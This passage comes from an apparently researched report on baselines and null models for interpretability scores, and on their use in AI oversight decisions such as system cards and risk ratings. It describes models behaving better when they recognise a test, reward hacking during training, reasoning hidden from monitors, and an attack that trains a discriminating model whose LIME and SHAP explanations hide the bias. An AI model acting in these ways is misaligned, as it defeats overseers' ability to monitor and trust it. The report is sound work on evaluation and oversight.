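Randomising the weights tests only whether a score depends on them. In the earlier TCAV example, replacing the zebra row with a random one such as (−1, −2, 3) changes its product with the concept vector from 1 to −5, and the score from 1 to 0. From this, an analyst can correctly conclude that the score depends on the weights but may still overlook that it ignores the photos. Replacing the zebra photos with photos of cucumbers or with noise, while keeping the original weights, reveals this because the score stays at 1.

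Guided backpropagation has the opposite problem. Its map changes with every new picture but barely changes when the later layers are randomised, so replacing the inputs does not reveal the problem.

| Score | Check on paper | Effect of random weights | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV before a linear output layer | The gradient is constant | Miss the problem, because the score changes | Replace the inputs |
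| Saliency maps from modified backward passes | Non-negative products approach rank one | Expose it if only the later layers are random | Choose another class |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Euler's theorem | Miss it if the analyst checks only whether the map changes | Compare the two maps, or their sums, on a random network |
| Attention rollout | Rows converge with depth | Expose it if attention is nearly uniform | Compare two output tokens |
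| Mutual information | The input determines the activations | Expose it, because the exact value stays the same | Vary the bin width |
| Similarity between wide layers | Expected score for unrelated tables | Inconclusive, because random networks preserve some input structure | Shuffle the pairing of examples |
| Interchange interventions with flexible maps | A map can store the answers | Often expose it | Try an algorithm that the network does not use |
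| Descriptions of autoencoder latents | None known | Expose it in many settings | Reinitialise the weights |

The third row shows that the choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of null. In a ReLU network without biases, replacing the weights completely changes both attribution maps, so each passes the usual test. The analyst has to compare the two maps to notice that they are still identical to each other.

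### Criticism of weight randomisation

Researchers have used weight randomisation to reject some saliency methods and to rank the rest. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the task. Each image in the usual digit dataset contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network highlights the digit. The map for a random network may highlight it too, even if the method depends on the weights.

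Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which they knew what the map should show. One task used pairs of photos, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the object from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed and the test gave no reason to prefer either.

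These experiments show that guided backpropagation can reflect training. They don't refute the finding that it largely ignores the later layers, because the random network differed from the trained one in every layer. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions about images did not directly transfer to text, so results may also depend on the kind of data.

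Binder and colleagues object to how the randomisation test measures change. Structural similarity, the usual measure, depends on the covariance between two maps. A map of random noise has no covariance with any other map, so its similarity is close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. The test therefore favours methods that produce noisy maps, such as the gradient of a deep ReLU network.

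They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random, because strong activations from the lower layers still tend to dominate the output. If two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one are at least ten times as large, the group with the smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a neuron with random weights. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal also bypasses the random layer. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones, so a similar map was appropriate.

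Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map, but in the version they published in 2023 they warn against making it a primary criterion for choosing a method. They suggest measuring change only in features that the unrandomised layers respond to, and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. These fixes depend on the architecture, so the test would lose its generality.

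*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) collects these criticisms and proposes more general fixes. The paper recommends scaling maps by their average squared value instead of their extremes, and randomising layers from the input upwards or all at once. To reduce the advantage of noise, its "smooth" test averages each method's maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. For the plain gradient, this average is by definition a SmoothGrad map, so the revised test evaluates SmoothGrad instead of the plain gradient.

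Their "efficient" test avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values of each map into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram and reports

(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights)/entropy with trained weights.

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce a more complex map for a random network. They found that no method was consistently best across their tasks.

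This repair has its own flaw, because a histogram does not record where the values are. Suppose the trained network's map has ten bright pixels on a dog's head, and the random network's map has ten equally bright pixels scattered over the background. The histograms are identical, so the score is zero, although the maps highlight different parts of the image.

### Testing circuits against random circuits

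A circuit is a small set of a network's attention heads and fully connected layers, together with the connections (edges) between them, that supposedly performs one task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. Two were in small trained transformers, one that continues repeated sequences (induction) and one that completes documentation for code. The last two were in GPT-2 Small. One identifies who receives an object in a sentence, and the other completes a date range with a later year.

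Their strict tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** without the circuit, the rest of the model performs in a way that is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** no edge is as dispensable as the edges of a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
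|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Recipient of an object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes a test when the test finds no significant violation, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations. The Bonferroni correction also makes the minimality test easier to pass, because the test looks for unnecessary edges and a stricter threshold makes them harder to find.

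More flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random circuits from the same trained model. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits did, even when the random ones were 90% of the model's size, so they are clearly not arbitrary parts of the network. But beating random circuits does not show that every part of a circuit is necessary. The researchers could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit and about 20% from the other without making either less faithful.

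The measured damage also depends on how a circuit is removed. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead, so they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### When several explanations fit

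Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail. Estimation error includes results that vary with the random seed or the sample, and results that lack a needed statistical correction, as in the salmon study. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is measuring a different quantity from the one in the claim. Standard statistics can address estimation error, and null models can reveal much of the fourth failure. Non-identifiability is harder to fix, as their smallest example shows.

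A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit keeps some of these nodes and sets the others to zero.

| Nodes kept | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network (A and B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

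On ordinary inputs, the circuits "only A" and "only B" both match the network perfectly. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't distinguish them, because both have one node, and neither does a comparison with random networks, because both fit equally well. Forcing each node to 1 resolves the ambiguity, because only the circuit with both nodes then gives the right output every time.

Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one of the permitted kind that best answers the chosen questions. For probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders, the usual obstacle is that too many explanations fit the data, so researchers need to restrict which ones count. For circuits and interventions, the usual obstacle is that several pathways are each sufficient. Researchers then need to ask more questions, usually by intervening on more components, which cannot increase the number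 of explanations that answer every question exactly. If several explanations remain, researchers should report them all.

The position paper also considers five alternative views, one of which is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many improved methods, such as probes of limited capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. This reply is less convincing for analytic reductions, because repeated sampling cannot make a constant gradient informative, and the repair for layer normalisation came from algebra.

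Mechanistic realists believe that a network implements one true algorithm. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but a realist still needs evidence to identify that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but this doesn't settle the choice when two are equally simple, as with A and B. Another group treats explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. Such explanations can describe what a network does, but they can't show that a particular component performs a particular step. Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness, and they too need a baseline to know whether it helped.

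Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory research from their framework because it aims to find hypotheses rather than test them. They also exempt studies of what people understand from an explanation, where fidelity to the network is not the goal.

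## Baselines for scores used in oversight decisions

Researchers who are only looking for hypotheses can do without null models, but a developer that cites a score when deciding whether to release an AI system needs them, because it is making a claim and other people bear the risk if the score is uninformative. In 2025 and 2026, developers brought interpretability scores into such decisions mainly through system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and safety tests.

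### Scores in Anthropic's system cards

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* therefore has sections on probing the model's internal representations of being evaluated and on inhibiting them. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of a proposal for pragmatic interpretability research, reports that the model's misalignment rate in one evaluation rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction from its activations. The review calls 8% more realistic, but the two rates alone don't establish that, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction can disrupt a model. The relevant baseline is the misalignment rate after subtracting random directions of the same length. If that rate were also about 8%, the result would not be evidence about evaluation awareness.

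Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring activations during reinforcement learning. According to two sets of third-party notes, *Section 4b* and *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated pipeline sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which certain SAE latents exceeded their 99th percentile. These latents stood for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task as intended). One latent, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active on words like "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

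If a pipeline flags transcripts in which a latent's activation exceeds its 99th percentile, and that percentile comes from the same transcripts, each latent flags 1% of them, or 100 out of 10,000, even if its label is wrong. The number of flags is then uninformative, and reviewers would have to read the flagged transcripts to learn whether the latent is useful. They could read the 100 flagged by a latent labeled "guilt" mixed with 100 flagged by random latents, without knowing which are which. If they found misconduct in 30 of the guilt latent's transcripts and 2 of the others, the latent would be a useful filter, even if it responded only to the word "dishonest".

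The clearest single score is in the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) discusses in detail in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal readouts connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

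Earlier models are a reasonable baseline for a trend but not a null, because all four figures could include the same share of false positives. Pairing each transcript with the readouts from a different transcript would give a direct null. If 35% of the mismatched pairs still scored 6 or higher, the judge would mostly be responding to the text of the transcript.

A similar check would help with tools that translate activations into text. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* describes Anthropic's use of such a tool, which indicated in about 29% of test sessions that the model represented being evaluated without mentioning it. *White-Box Interpretability* notes that one technique of this kind may confabulate, but that consistent mentions of a concept across positions count as solid evidence. Consistent mentions are weaker evidence if the tool can guess the concept from context, since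 neighbouring positions share most of their context. A second tool that sees only the text would show how often the concept can be guessed without activations. Anthropic also inhibited the representations of being evaluated and found slightly more deception and cooperation with misuse, which supports the readouts if inhibiting random directions doesn't have the same effect.

### From scores to risk ratings

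These scores bear on Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument partly on the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

There is no publicly known case in which a trivial score changed a decision about an AI system. Anthropic's rating did change from "very low" to "low", but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes this to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating stayed at "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and it was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, although the evaluation-awareness score had risen from 36% to 43%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most of Anthropic's ratings lead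 to good decisions but describes them as ultimately "a function of vibes". If he is right, outsiders can't tell how much weight any one score had, so a trivial score could have had some influence without their knowing.

### Safety cases, outside assessors and European rules

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk, used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before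 public release. OpenAI tests whether the model follows intended behaviour and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

Such tests examine behaviour, so they do not require an interpretability score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not seem to use one either, since no section title in its chapters on alignment and monitorability mentions probes or sparse autoencoders. This could change if visible reasoning becomes less informative. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, monitors that read the text would miss more, and developers would have a stronger reason to rely on activations.

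Outside assessors may also bring in more interpretability scores. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) proposes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire. An assessor with such ties can still do careful work, but publishing the null scores would let others check the results without trusting the assessor.

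European rules on general-purpose models leave room for judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet the EU's code of practice for these models. To decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold, OpenAI combines evaluation results with a "holistic judgment" that includes how robust the evaluation methods are, so a missing baseline would be relevant.

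The EU's AI Act also entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them. It does not prescribe an attribution method, and different methods can give different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A lender could also formally comply by giving every applicant the gradient map of a linear model, which would be the same for all of them.

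### Six lines to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. Several items would expose problems described in earlier sections. For example, in the first item they ask for the exact output that the attribution explains, such as a logit or a probability. They also ask for any rescaling before display, which can hide a change of sign or size, and for the approximation budget, which affects the size of integrated gradients after layer normalisation.

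Their checklist covers only attributions and has no item for the score expected without learning. The standard below extends it to other interpretability scores.

| Line | What to report | Closest items in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The layer, the output and every operation between them | Model and output |
| Known reduction | Any simpler quantity that the score equals or approaches, and the conditions | Axioms; known failure modes |
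| Analytic null | The expected score and its spread without learned structure | None |
| Randomised models | Scores on named null models, with the number of draws | Sanity checks |
| Effect size | The difference from the null in meaningful units, with an interval | Seeds and uncertainty |
| Held-out behaviour | A prediction about new inputs or interventions, and the result | Faithfulness or stability |

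The developer should also state what kind of claim the score supports. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes descriptive, predictive, causal and mechanistic claims, and asks researchers to report which alternatives they could not rule out. For example, "a probe can find gender in layer 10" is a descriptive claim, but "the model does not use gender" is a causal one and needs evidence from an intervention.

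### A claim that a model does not use gender

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model that outputs one number, the log-odds of approval. The supplier claims that the model "does not use" gender and offers a TCAV score as evidence. The supplier took 200 applications from women and 200 from men, resampled them 30 times, and each time used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the concept vector. Fourteen resamples gave a score of 1 and sixteen gave a score of 0, for a mean of 0.47. This mean does not differ significantly from 0.5 (p = 0.72), so the supplier concludes that gender has no effect.

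**Layer.** The supplier computed the score after the final normalisation, where only an affine map separates the activations from the output.

The score at this layer is known to reduce to the sign of one dot product, so the 0.47 is a share of resamples, not of applications. That dot product equals the difference between women's and men's average log-odds, which the supplier could have calculated from the outputs alone.

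Under the analytic null, if the concept vectors have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, about 35% of models with a random output layer would get the same reassuring result.

The supplier could report scores for 100 copies of the model with a random output layer and 20 copies with random blocks but the original embeddings. These copies cannot show that the test would detect gender if gender affected the model's output, so the supplier also needs a copy with a known gender bias.

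Suppose a quarter of the women are self-employed, and the supplier trains a copy that lowers their log-odds by 0.6 and raises those of other women by 0.2. The average change for women is −0.15 + 0.15 = 0, so the gap in average log-odds stays the same and the TCAV score hardly moves. The supplier's test would therefore miss the bias, even though a self-employed woman whose chance of approval was 50% now has a chance of 35%.

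Suppose the original model is tested on 200 applications from women and 200 from men, and women's average log-odds of approval are 0.05 lower than men's, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The standard error of the difference is √(4/200 + 4/200) = 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from −0.44 to 0.34. At the lower end, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval would drop to 39%. The data are therefore compatible with both no gap and a serious one. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 3,000 applications from each group.

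The p-value does not reflect this uncertainty, and it also depends on how many resamples the supplier draws. A gap of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.2 should give a positive product in about 40% of resamples. With 1,000 resamples instead of 30, the difference from 50% would almost certainly be significant, even if the supplier added no new applications.

**Held-out behaviour.** The supplier takes 1,000 new applications, changes only the names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, and runs the model on both versions. Comparing each application with its altered version removes most of the noise. The supplier should report how many decisions flip and how the changes vary between groups, because the average change could again be zero for the biased model.

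If no decision flips, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that changing the stated gender alters fewer than 0.3% of decisions on similar applications. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the model "does not use gender", because the model could still respond to indirect signs, such as a career break after the birth of a child.

### The cost at frontier scale

The standard rarely requires retraining a frontier model with shuffled labels, which would be far too expensive for a routine check. The algebra takes no compute, and most null models need no retraining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. For the evaluation-awareness score, a developer could estimate the false-positive rate to within about 7 percentage points by judging mismatched readouts for only 200 transcripts.

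Sparse autoencoders are a harder case because each random network needs its own autoencoder. If the budget is limited, training one autoencoder on a single layer of a full-size random copy would be better than using a smaller model for the comparison. In the experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks came closer to trained ones as the models grew, so a null score from a small model could be too low and make the large model's latents look better than they are.

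### Weak nulls and false reassurance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls a comparison with random weights "a low bar". Almost any trained network differs from a random one, so a claim about safety training needs a closer comparison, such as the checkpoint from just before that training. Researchers can also choose a null that their preferred explanation is sure to beat. The paper proposes making them disclose the choice. For a score that supports a release decision, it would be safer to fix the null before anyone sees the results, as medical trials do with their main outcome.

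Passing all these comparisons could also create false confidence. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that explain a prediction by altering the input many times. The attackers trained a model that discriminated on real data but whose explanations showed no sign of it. The altered inputs look unlike real ones, so the model can behave differently on them. Randomising the weights does not reveal the deception, because the explanation does depend on the weights. The held-out test therefore has to use realistic inputs.

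Null models measure how often a method raises false alarms, but not what it misses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators of that model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Mismatched readouts would not expose a blind spot shared by the evaluator and the model. Testing a model with a planted problem could expose it, if people or a different model family designed the problem.

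These objections are good reasons to add planted problems and realistic tests, but not to leave out the null. A reader can discount a score that is no higher than its null, whatever the other tests show.

### Usefulness on a downstream task

For monitoring, a better test of an interpretability method is whether it helps people do a practical task. A bank that uses a probe to detect fraud doesn't need to know whether training created the signal, and a probe on a random network would be just as valuable if it caught as many cases. The same applies to Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, where the relevant baseline is a cheaper detector, such as a language model that reads the transcript.

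*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) includes a test of this kind. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers gave these descriptions to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agents outperformed baselines and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. The researchers also applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. They checked those findings with independent methods, which makes the findings more convincing than a plausible description alone.

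Such a test is possible only when someone knows the right answer. Researchers know it for a model they deliberately misaligned, but nobody knows whether a new model has undiscovered misalignment. Success at finding planted problems is therefore indirect evidence about new models, because natural problems may be harder to find.

A downstream test also needs a baseline. If an agent solves seven of ten cases with the descriptions and six of ten without them, the difference could easily be chance. Even a larger gain might come from the extra text prompting the agent to consider more possibilities. Giving the agent descriptions of a different model's activations would test that. If it solved just as many cases with those, the descriptions would be useful as prompts but would not be evidence about the model under investigation.
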